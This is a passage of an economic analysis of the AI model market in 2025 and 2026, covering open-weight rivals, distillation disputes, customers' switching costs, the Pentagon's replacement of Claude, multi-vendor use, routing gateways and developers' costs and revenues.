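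This reading is plausible, but two events can't establish it. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the one in July also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate out these other influences. He also has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu AI or MiniMax, so his data can't show whether R1 would have lowered their share prices just as much. The fall in Nvidia's shares was a poor forecast of demand for its chips, since its quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

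Within days of K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Published weights can ease such a shortage because other hosts can serve the extra customers. But when Moonshot announced K3, it had scheduled the weights for later release. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, so it needs more hardware than many hosts are likely to have. For the biggest models, competition among hosts may therefore start later and involve fewer companies.

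Taboga expects open-weight models to move profits around the industry rather than eliminate them, as free software has done since the 1990s. Linux is free, but Microsoft and Amazon earn money by running it for customers in their clouds. In AI, profits could go to companies with data centres, popular applications or long-standing customers. Taboga acknowledges that developers who depend mostly on selling access to their models would have the most to lose.

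### Copying closed models

Open-weight developers may catch up partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. Taboga notes that the companies dispute such claims, that no court has ruled on them, and that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

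If distillation works well, a closed developer pays for research that its rivals can copy cheaply, and its lead is worth less. But distillation may work less well on long tasks. A copy learns from the situations that the original model encountered, but its own mistakes take it into others. If the probability of such a mistake is ε at each step, the probability of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. With a 1% chance per step, that is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100.

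The formula treats every step as independent and doesn't account for whether the copy can recover from mistakes. Models trained by reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get rewards for success, can learn to do this. A developer could add this training after distillation. Closed developers also hide much of their models' reasoning, which removes some of the most useful material to copy. Taboga considers it an open question how much protection all of this gives.

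### Open-weight models from outside China

Some customers avoid Chinese models regardless of price. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A US bill to keep federal agencies from using AI developed by foreign adversaries had not passed by August 2026. A company can keep its data from a Chinese developer by running the model's weights on a domestic host, but any flaws in the model remain.

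Western developers now offer alternatives. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have all released open-weight models, and Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted with one in July 2026. In late October the French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web. No Mistral model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter in early December.

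Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The Rundown AI reported that month that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. By 7 December Ergo had processed 2.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, about a quarter of Opus 5.5's total for the week, though some of that use probably came from customers trying out a new model. Amazon can profit from a free model by selling the computing time to run it. But it also resells Claude and owns a stake in Anthropic, so it would lose some of its other income if customers switched from Claude to Ergo.

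## What it costs a customer to change model

A company that moves its work from Claude to a cheaper model such as Ergo saves on every token, but it first faces a switching cost, which is everything it spends or loses in making the change. This includes engineers' time, extra mistakes during the transition, and know-how that only helps with the old model. Upgrading to a newer model from the same vendor usually costs much less than changing vendor, because more of the company's earlier work carries over.

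### What the customer has to redo

Suppose an insurer has an assistant that reads claims, looks up policies and drafts replies for staff to check. The API call is the easiest part to change. To switch to a newer model from the same vendor, an engineer may only need to edit the model's name in the code. Switching vendors requires a new account and perhaps a different format for requests and error messages. But many vendors accept requests in OpenAI's format, and aggregators use a single format for every model they sell, which Demirer and colleagues credit with lowering switching costs.

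Prompts take longer to adapt. The insurer's developers may have spent months adding instructions that correct mistakes, such as a warning never to promise a payout. A different model might not need the warning, or might follow it so literally that it won't discuss payouts at all. To find out, the developers have to run the new model on past claims and compare its drafts with good replies. An upgrade from the same vendor needs the same tests but will probably cause fewer unexpected problems. If the insurer has no test set, building one could be a large part of the work of its first migration, though it can reuse the tests for the next.

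The assistant also depends on software that carries out the steps the model requests, such as looking up a policy, and sends back the results. Models differ in how reliably they use tools and in when they stop to ask for help, so developers often have to adjust this software when they change model. They can keep the connections to their tools if they use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

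Changing to another vendor's model is harder if the current vendor also runs the customer's agent software. Xu and colleagues note, for example, that Notion's Claude-based feature runs on Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. A company in that position would have to replace the agent software too if it left Anthropic.

Stored documents add little to the cost of changing model. Search systems often hold documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, and one model's embeddings don't work with another's. But at 10 cents per million tokens, converting a billion tokens of documents again would cost $100. The insurer can also avoid that cost by replacing only the model that writes replies and keeping the one that makes the embeddings.

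Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own examples, makes changing model more expensive because the customer has to repeat it. An insurer that has fine-tuned a closed model can keep its examples but usually can't take the resulting weights elsewhere. It has to fine-tune and test any new model, even one from the same vendor. If it fine-tuned an open-weight model, it can move the weights to another host and change vendor without changing model.

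Claims contain medical details, so before sending them to a new vendor the insurer has to check how that vendor stores data, negotiate a contract and perhaps satisfy a regulator. This can take longer than the engineering. An existing contract will often cover a vendor's newer models. The insurer can also avoid a new contract by using a cloud that sells several developers' models, though it would still have to review the new model.

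### When a move pays for itself

A move has paid for itself once the monthly gain adds up to the one-off cost:

months to recover the cost = *M* / (*sB* − *L*)

*B* is the current monthly bill, *s* is the fraction of it that the new model would save, *L* is the monthly cost of any loss in quality, and *M* is the cost of migrating. If *L* is larger than *sB*, the firm never recovers *M*.

A firm that spends $50,000 a month on tokens would save $35,000 a month by switching to a model that costs 70% less. If the cheaper model also got 2,000 more replies wrong each month, and each took $10 of staff time to fix, the corrections would cost $20,000 and reduce the monthly saving to $15,000. At that rate, the firm would need 13.3 months to recover a migration cost of $200,000.

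That may be longer than either model stays current, given how quickly Demirer and colleagues saw new models replace the leading ones on OpenRouter. The firm could keep some of the benefit by upgrading to the new vendor's next model, so what matters most is how long the price gap between the vendors lasts. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Monthly gain | Months to recover the cost |
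|---|---|---|
| **None** | $15,000 | 13.3 |
| **The old vendor cuts its price by 20%** | $5,000 | 40 |
| **The quality loss is $5,000 a month** | $30,000 | 6.7 |
| **The migration costs $50,000** | $15,000 | 3.3 |
| **The bill and the quality loss are ten times as large** | $150,000 | 1.3 |

Anthropic cut input and output prices by 20% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a firm that began a migration in summer 2026 could have lost most of its expected gain by September.

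The last row assumes that the migration still costs $200,000. This is plausible if the firm runs one application at a larger scale, because it only has to rewrite each prompt once. Heavy users therefore have the most reason to move. The startup Lindy's full move from Claude to DeepSeek fits this pattern. If its reported saving of several million dollars came to $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month, Lindy would recover a $200,000 migration cost in less than a month, provided quality held up.

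Upgrading within one vendor is an easier decision because *M* is small. If the new model costs the same and works better, *s* is zero and *L* is negative, so the firm gains every month without saving anything on tokens.

### What customers did when new models arrived

Most customers who changed model in 2025 stayed with their vendor. In the mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures (2025), 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor over the past year, 23% had kept the same model, and 11% had changed vendor. About one in seven of those who changed model therefore changed vendor. Many upgraded quickly, with 45% of Anthropic's users in the survey adopting Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of its release. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic and benefits if Anthropic's customers look loyal, but usage data show a similar pattern.

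Demirer and colleagues studied model launches on OpenRouter with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it and attributes any sudden break to the event. They plotted daily tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, and for the five most popular models at the time, from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. They found that 3.7 replaced Claude 3.5 almost one for one and took little usage from rivals.

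The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is that nothing else changed demand at the same time. If a large app had joined OpenRouter that week and chosen Claude 3.7, its traffic would look like an effect of the launch. The second is that the launch didn't automatically move users off an old model that OpenRouter was retiring. If it did, the drop in Claude 3.5 use would be weak evidence of what customers preferred. A better test would give some randomly chosen customers access to the new model and compare them with the rest, but the researchers had no such experiment.

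Total token counts can also hide changes that cancel out, such as some customers leaving GPT-4o for Claude while others start using GPT-4o. And 20 days is too short for a company that has to rebuild an agent or complete a security review before switching, so the method detects quick upgrades better than slow changes of vendor.

Other launches followed different patterns:

- Claude 4 Sonnet also took most of its early use from its predecessor, but demand for Claude 3.7 remained substantial. The researchers take this as evidence of differences that public tests miss. Some customers may simply not have retested their prompts yet.
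- When GPT-4o arrived on Microsoft's Azure in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular older models dropped at once. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure in that period, so this was probably upgrading within one vendor.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro caused no sudden break, but demand for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's V3 flattened as it grew. Gradual switching between vendors would look like this.
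- Grok Code Fast 1 was free on the coding app Roo Code and still left Claude 4 Sonnet's growth unchanged.

Customers who stay with a vendor may be locked in, or they may find its models the best for the job. OpenRouter's customers can try another vendor without opening a new account or changing their request format, so neither obstacle explains why Claude users stayed with Claude. They may have stayed because their prompts and habits were suited to Claude, or because they found it better at coding. Menlo's respondents mostly chose models for performance rather than price, which supports the second explanation.

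Market shares can shift quickly even when few customers switch vendors. Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses' spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, so 58% of mid-2025 spending was new. Some of the new spending came from existing applications, but a company building a new application can choose any vendor without migrating anything. Taboga counts switching costs among the assets that protect established developers from open-weight rivals, but in a market growing this fast, they protect a shrinking share of total spending.

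Some companies also change models for reasons other than price or quality. Hale (2026) reported in October that Meta and Microsoft wanted to rely less on outside AI (*Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*). Both develop their own models, so they need a replacement vendor less than most customers do.

### Forced moves in 2026

Companies that choose to switch are probably the ones that find it easiest, so forced switches are a useful check on how hard switching is. The clearest case is the US Defense Department, which used Claude on classified networks, including in Maven, a Palantir system for analysing intelligence. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department refused. On 3 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and had six months to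 phase out its models, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

People familiar with the dispute expected the Pentagon to need three months or longer to replace Anthropic's tools, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Parameter reported an estimate of 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* noted that removing telecoms and cloud vendors on security grounds had taken months or years.

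The move took about seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Palantir work, including Maven, had finished moving "months ago", which suggests that part took about four months at most. By 5 October the department had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

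The work involved most of the same layers as the insurer's case. Operators had to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, re-examine how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements behaved as expected. Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software, and developers faced losing agents they had built to process large volumes of data, according to Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*. Contractors expected security recertification to take months.

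Staff had to learn the new models' weaknesses as well. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a researcher named Kahn worries that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Users who had built the most customized workflows would be the most affected.

Technical work accounted for only part of the seven months. Air Force Times reported in March that some users were putting off the switch, and that others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. Yet some military contractors had begun cutting ties with Anthropic within days of the designation, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Most businesses don't run classified networks, so they could probably move faster than the department did, though they might also have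 fewer engineers to spare.

The cost of the move is unknown. The department declined to discuss the specifics with Scientific American, and Michael gave no figure in September. Accounts conflict on how the move affected quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change hadn't hampered operations. Both men have an interest in presenting the move as a success. But in March, an IT contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

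Both accounts may be accurate, because rival models improved between March and September. A customer who moves slowly can end up with a better replacement than was available at the start. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to the lack of API access and agents on the department's unclassified AI platform, not to the quality of its models.

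A second cut-off came with no phase-out. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government cited national security. Because the order covered only those two models, customers could switch to an older Claude model without changing vendor. They had also had little time to build around the new models, so the loss of capability probably hurt them more than the work of migrating.

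### Whether moving is getting easier

Coding agents can now do much of the engineering in a migration. An agent can rewrite the API calls, try different prompts and rerun the tests until the new model's results are good enough. If agents cut the cost of the migration in the example from $200,000 to $50,000, the firm would recover the money in 3.3 months rather than 13.3. Agents help most when a company already has good tests, and they can do little to speed up a contract negotiation.

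Hosted agents and stored context, however, make switching harder. After a year, the insurer's assistant might have thousands of notes on past cases, such as which repair shops overcharge and which documents customers forget. A new model can read those notes if the insurer keeps them as text files, but if they are stored in a vendor's memory system with no way to export them, the insurer loses them when it leaves. Consumers face the same problem with their chat histories, but a business can lose what a whole department has learned.

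Vendors can also influence how hard it is to leave. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a developer decides how much to charge and how much information and tooling to publish. Publishing more makes its model easier to adapt, but it also helps the customer adopt a rival's model later, for example by letting the customer reuse parts of its testing process. The developer's best strategy depends on how much customers learn that is useful only with its own model:

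- If they learn little, it publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave.
- If they learn more, it still charges a high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder.
- If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee and publishes more again, because their experience is enough to keep them.

A vendor with generous documentation and low prices may therefore be the hardest to leave. This result is theoretical, and it weakens if customers' experience carries over to rival models. Test sets, plain-text notes and standard tool connections do carry over, so a company that builds its agents around them keeps more bargaining power than one that relies on a vendor's hosted platform.

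## How companies use several vendors at once

Multi-homing means using several models or several vendors in the same period. Surveys tend to report it as one percentage, although it can describe different situations. Suppose an insurer pays OpenAI for staff chatbots and Anthropic for an assistant that reads claims. All of its claims work depends on Anthropic, even if the assistant uses two models, Claude Opus for difficult claims and Claude Haiku for simple ones. Using both vendors also doesn't mean that the insurer splits its tokens roughly evenly between them, or that it could send tomorrow's claims to another vendor's model without weeks of writing new prompts and testing them.

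The ability to switch vendors matters most for prices. Anthropic has little reason to charge an insurer less for claims work just because the insurer also has a ChatGPT subscription, but it does have a reason if the insurer could send those claims to another vendor next week.

### Firms that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2026, 16% of the US businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that by spring, 52% of the firms that used either developer used both. At April's adoption rates, that is about 23% of all firms. (The two rates add up to 66.7%, which double-counts firms that pay both, so 66.7 / 1.52 = 43.9% of firms paid at least one, and 52% of those is 23%.) By October, at least 28.6% paid both.

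In January, about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, while about 45% of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic. Each developer was losing around 4% of its business customers a month, so Ramp concluded that firms were adding Claude to ChatGPT rather than replacing one with the other.

Counting cancellations can miss a lot of switching, though, because a firm can move most of its work to Claude and keep a few ChatGPT seats. In May, Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. In the April figures, about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI, so at most about a third could have left OpenAI. Some of the 43% must have dropped a smaller vendor, or moved their work without cancelling the old contract.

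Ramp suggested two explanations for the overlap in January. Different teams may prefer different tools, or firms may be trying a second vendor before settling on one. In the second case, the overlap should eventually shrink, but it was still growing in October.

### Several models, with most of the work on one

Microsoft's Azure cloud records each firm's daily use of each model, so Demirer and colleagues could see how firms divided their work, which payment records can't show. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But among firms that used at least two models in June 2025, most sent more than 90% of their usage to one. A substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. The researchers think most of these firms were experimenting rather than matching different models to different tasks.

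Upgrades may explain some of the more even splits. A firm that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in mid-June would appear to divide its work equally between them, even if it never ran both on the same day.

Azure data is also poorly suited to measuring how many firms use several vendors. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure during the study, so the increase mostly reflects firms using several OpenAI models. The data doesn't cover other clouds, so a firm that ran half its work on Claude through Amazon would appear to use only OpenAI.

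### What the newer surveys count

Surveys and usage data from late 2025 and 2026 give much higher percentages, partly because many of them include light use. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 large companies, 81% were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Including tests raises the figures considerably. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of the companies used Anthropic's models in production, while over 63% were either using or testing them. OpenAI still received about 56% of spending, so using or testing three families did not mean splitting spending evenly among them.

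By October 2025, 78% of companies on Databricks' platform used two or more model families, and the share using at least three had risen from 36% to 59% in three months, according to SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026*. The figures come from Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than 20,000 customers, though SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the data can't be statistically generalized to all enterprises.

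Databricks' newer index, which covers companies that use its gateway, seems to show an even faster change. In July 2026, 64% of them had used only one provider. By 2 November, that share had fallen to 28%, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l'essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026), so 72% had used at least two.

Much of that fall could come from the way Databricks counts. For each company active in a given week, it counts every provider the company has used since 20 July, even if the company tried it only once. A company can therefore leave the single-provider group but never return to it. If 5% of the remaining single-provider companies tried a second provider each week, those trials alone would reduce the group's share from 64% to about 30% in fifteen weeks (64 × 0.95¹⁵ = 29.7), which is nearly the whole fall.

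Okta, which sells software for signing in to workplace applications, found that a majority of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. The share using only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since May. The data cover more than 20,000 organisations, but they count finished applications rather than access to models. Microsoft 365 and GitHub both count as Microsoft. A company that uses Microsoft 365 and buys some ChatGPT seats would count as having two AI vendors, even if nobody there builds anything on a model. The data also leave out models that companies reach through gateways and clouds, so the count could be too low for technical users.

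Both Databricks and Okta sell products that are more useful to customers with many vendors.

### Which vendor gets the main role

Companies that build AI agents need a platform to decide which steps run when, what each agent can access, and what happens if a step fails. In August 2026, VentureBeat asked companies which platforms they used and which was their main one. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that OpenAI's was the main platform at 52 of the 75 companies that used it (69%), compared with 17 of 45 (38%) for Anthropic's. Companies that used both are counted in both groups.

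This suggests that many companies used Anthropic's platform as a secondary one. That is consistent with Anthropic's lead in Ramp's adoption data for the same month, because a firm can pay a vendor without building its systems around it. Anthropic also had more potential customers relative to existing ones than OpenAI did. Thirty-six companies were considering Anthropic's platform for the next year and 45 already used it, compared with 41 considering OpenAI's and 75 using it.

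The 69% and 38% are rough figures. Even with random samples of this size, the 31-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The respondents also chose to take part, and most were from mid-sized companies outside technology. Microsoft's platform led the survey in spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. Companies don't rebuild their agents every month, so most of those shifts probably came from changes in who answered.

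Some respondents wanted to avoid depending on one developer. Thirty-three percent of respondents expected that by the end of 2026 they would manage their agents with a mix of a model developer's tools and outside ones, while 26% expected to rely on a service the developer manages. When asked for their main concern about letting a developer control how agents are managed, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in.

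### How quickly work moves

On Databricks' gateway, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2% to 38% of closed-model tokens in the six weeks to early November, while Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5% to 0.6%, according to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), a machine-written news summary. Data from Vercel's gateway similarly show models losing popularity within about six weeks, though Ogouchi (2026) advises caution about this finding in *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*.

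Part of Opus 5.5's gain must have come from customers upgrading from older Claude models. But OpenAI had been gaining share on the gateway before Opus 5.5 arrived, so some work probably moved between vendors too. A few heavy users could account for much of the shift while most companies kept the vendors they had. LeMagIT's *IA : la dépendance en accéléré (étude)* (2026) reports that a November study by the research firm Tercio found organisations in France becoming more dependent on AI suppliers, with their plans for independence still at an early stage.

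### How a gateway chooses a model

A routing gateway is software that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. A typical one handles a request like this:

1. The application sends the request to the gateway, either naming a model or leaving the choice open.
2. The gateway rules out models that the company doesn't allow for this kind of data, or that can't accept a prompt of this length.
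3. It estimates how well each remaining model would do the task. A simple gateway follows fixed rules, such as using a cheap model for all translation. A more elaborate one has a small model that predicts the result from earlier requests.
4. It compares the price and speed of the models that are good enough, and sends the request to the best option.
5. If that model is down or too slow, the gateway tries a fallback that the company has chosen in advance.
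6. It records the cost and, where possible, whether the answer was any good.

Choosing between hosts of the same open-weight model, as OpenRouter does, is easier because the gateway can mostly skip the third step.

Databricks' coding tests show how a router might use different models. The tasks come from its own engineers' work, so the results may not carry over to other companies. Le Monde Informatique reports the figures for Luna and Opus, and Le Fil IA reports those for Fable.

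| | Tasks passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 89.1% | $0.05 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 89.1% | $1.62 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 96% | $7.47 |

If *c* is the cost of running the task, *q* is the chance of passing and *F* is what a failure costs the company, then:

expected cost = *c* + (1 − *q*)*F*

Luna fails as often as Opus 5.5 but costs less, so it is always the better choice by this formula. Fable costs $7.42 more per task than Luna and avoids about seven failures in every hundred tasks, so it is worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than roughly $110 (7.42 / 0.069).

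A router can also try the cheap model first and use the expensive one only when the result fails a test. Starting with Luna and sending its failures to Fable would cost about $0.86 per task on average (0.05 + 0.109 × 7.47), 88% less than using Fable for everything. This works for code that comes with good tests, but it is much harder for legal advice, where a wrong answer can look fine.

A gateway makes vendors compete for each request, rather than mainly when a customer signs a contract or builds an application. Suppose three vendors' models are good enough for 70% of a company's requests, and only one vendor's flagship can handle the other 30%. If the cheapest vendor raises its price above a rival's, the gateway can move the 70% to the rival the same day, without anyone at the company making a decision. The vendor with the flagship can still charge a high price for the difficult 30%. Routing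 therefore pushes down prices for routine work much more than for the hardest work, a pattern that resembles the price cuts of 2026.

Companies are still far from choosing models on price alone. Opus 5.5 became the most used closed model on Databricks' gateway even though Luna did equally well on Databricks' tests for about a thirtieth of the cost. Customers may have harder tasks than the tests include, or prompts that suit Claude. A gateway gives every model the same request format, but companies that switch models still have to adapt their prompts and check the results.

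Caching also discourages switching models in the middle of a task. Opus 5.5 can reread a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens for 2 cents at its September price. Moving that conversation to GPT-6.1 Sol would cost 20 cents for the first reading, even though Sol's input price is half that of Opus. A router therefore usually does better to choose a model once per task than at every step.

### What routing saves

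Databricks advertises that its Smart Routing feature lowers cost per task by 30% while matching the quality of frontier models. Databricks sells the feature, and the saving depends heavily on what a customer was doing before. Based on Databricks' own tests, a company that used Fable for everything could cut its cost per task by 78% without any routing, by changing its default to Opus 5.5. The 38% saving in AI Ping's test of routing between hosts was also reported by a company that provides routing. A 5.5% fee, like OpenRouter's, would also reduce a 30% saving to about 26%.

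In Ramp's data for August 2026, only 6.4% of AI-buying businesses, or 3.6% of all businesses, paid for a routing platform, though payment records don't show gateways that companies build themselves. Making cheaper models the default for staff gives firms some of the same savings on routine work, but can leave people with too weak a model for the difficult parts. Large companies also choose a different model for each application, and Wang and colleagues report that this has become more common as fine-tuning has declined.

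### A few buyers supply most of the money

Among businesses on Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. That share has held steady even as more businesses have started paying for AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. According to Kharazian's figures, the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm overall spent $16.32.

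If a vendor has 1,000 customers and ten of them supply 80% of its revenue in equal shares, each of the ten brings in about as much as 400 of the others. If one of the ten moves half its work elsewhere, the vendor loses 4% of its revenue, but its customer count doesn't change. A large customer can threaten to make such a move to negotiate a private discount, which won't appear in list prices.

Anthropic has depended on even fewer buyers. Two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied about $1.2 billion of the $5 billion in revenue it reached in 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic's top 1% of customers* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Cursor already offers models from several developers, so it can send less work to Claude without dropping it. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI. But Anthropic has bargaining power too. Programmers who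 want Claude could leave a coding product that removed it, and Anthropic sells them a competing product, Claude Code.

Concentrated buying can also make market shares fluctuate more. If 1,000 customers spend the same amount and each choose between two vendors by tossing a coin, a vendor's share will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If ten of them supply 80% of the spending, the standard deviation is nearly 13 points. In practice, big spenders don't choose randomly or independently. Kharazian describes the top 1% as highly correlated, consisting largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A better coding model could attract many of them in the same month, and a fall in venture funding could make many of them cut their budgets at the same time.

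Spending by the top 1% of firms by AI spending is already volatile. Their median per employee fell 9.7% in August to $7,205, and by October it was 42% higher. Ramp thought the August drop might partly reflect summer holidays, and it warns that the estimate is less stable than its figures for other firms because the group is small. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the heaviest spenders are also increasingly buying open-weight models, while first-time buyers still start with the big American developers.

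## What it costs to build and run a frontier model

When a large customer leaves, a developer loses the revenue at once but keeps most of its costs. It has already paid to train the model, and it often can't cancel the computing capacity it has reserved. These are fixed costs, meaning they don't depend on how many customers the developer has. Frontier developers have enormous fixed costs, while serving one more customer is cheap, and this limits how many developers a market can support.

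### Why fixed costs limit the number of sellers

A developer needs $2 billion in revenue to recover $1 billion in training costs if it keeps 50% of revenue after running costs. If competition cuts that margin to 10%, the developer needs $10 billion.

If customers spend $20 billion in total while these models are current, ten such developers can break even at a 50% margin, but only two can at 10%. In general:

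maximum number of developers = *mS* / *F*

*S* is total spending in the market, *m* is the margin over running costs, and *F* is each developer's fixed cost.

Larger developers also have lower costs per sale because they spread the cost of training over more sales. A $1 billion training run uses half the revenue of a developer that brings in $2 billion, but only a tenth of the revenue of one that brings in $10 billion. The larger developer can use the difference to cut prices or train a better model.

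A growing market can support more developers only if *F* doesn't grow with it. But developers choose how much to spend on training, and if the best model wins most customers, a bigger market gives them a reason to spend more. The economist John Sutton showed that industries like this can stay concentrated however large they become.

### What developers spend

The final training run has more public estimates than any other fixed cost. The estimates below come from Taboga, who cites Stanford's AI Index and DeepSeek's own figures, and from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which uses Epoch AI's records.

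| Model | Estimated computing cost of training |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | $5.4–5.6 million |
| **GPT-4** | $79 million |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | $170 million |
| **Gemini 1.0 Ultra** | $192 million |
| **GPT-4.5** | $340 million |

All of these models came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of a 2026 flagship. They also leave out much of the work behind each model. DeepSeek's figure, for instance, excludes its earlier research and test runs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the 63-fold gap between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek's more efficient design. But GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much computation, and comparing the two models can't show how much of the extra computation was due to inefficiency and how much to a deliberate choice to train on a larger scale.

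The same paper finds that a model that costs 1% more to train sells for about 0.43% more, and concludes that developers pass on only part of their training costs. The estimate is based on 18 models and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level under a stricter test. Models that cost more to train also tend to be larger and more expensive to run, which could explain their higher prices.

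Developers' accounts show that any one final training run makes up a small share of their spending. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times figure reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The $340 million for GPT-4.5's final run equals 1% of that. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including training, research and serving customers, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).

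Future commitments are far larger. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $121 billion of that will go to Google's cloud. Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in seven contracts examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), so it must pay for that capacity whether or not customers need it.

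Long contracts give big developers a cost advantage. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If that capacity had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have avoided its operating loss for the quarter. A small developer that can't credibly promise to pay for ten years may have to rent all its capacity at short notice.

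The contracts could also lead to price wars. If demand falls short, a developer still has to pay for its idle capacity, so it gains from any sale priced above the small extra cost of serving it. Several developers in that position could push prices well below what they need to cover their contracts.

Until 2026 Anthropic rented nearly all of its computing capacity, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of that year. It now plans to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate. Since chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, Anthropic will need much more money up front.

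### Revenues, margins and losses

The Anthropic figures below come from its published stock-market prospectus. OpenAI hasn't published one, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US regulator in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), and expects to list in 2027.

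| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue, second quarter of 2026** | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| **Revenue, third quarter** | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| **Adjusted operating margin, second quarter** | 19% | −150% |
| **Adjusted operating margin, third quarter** | 15% | −109% |
| **Adjusted operating result, third quarter** | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

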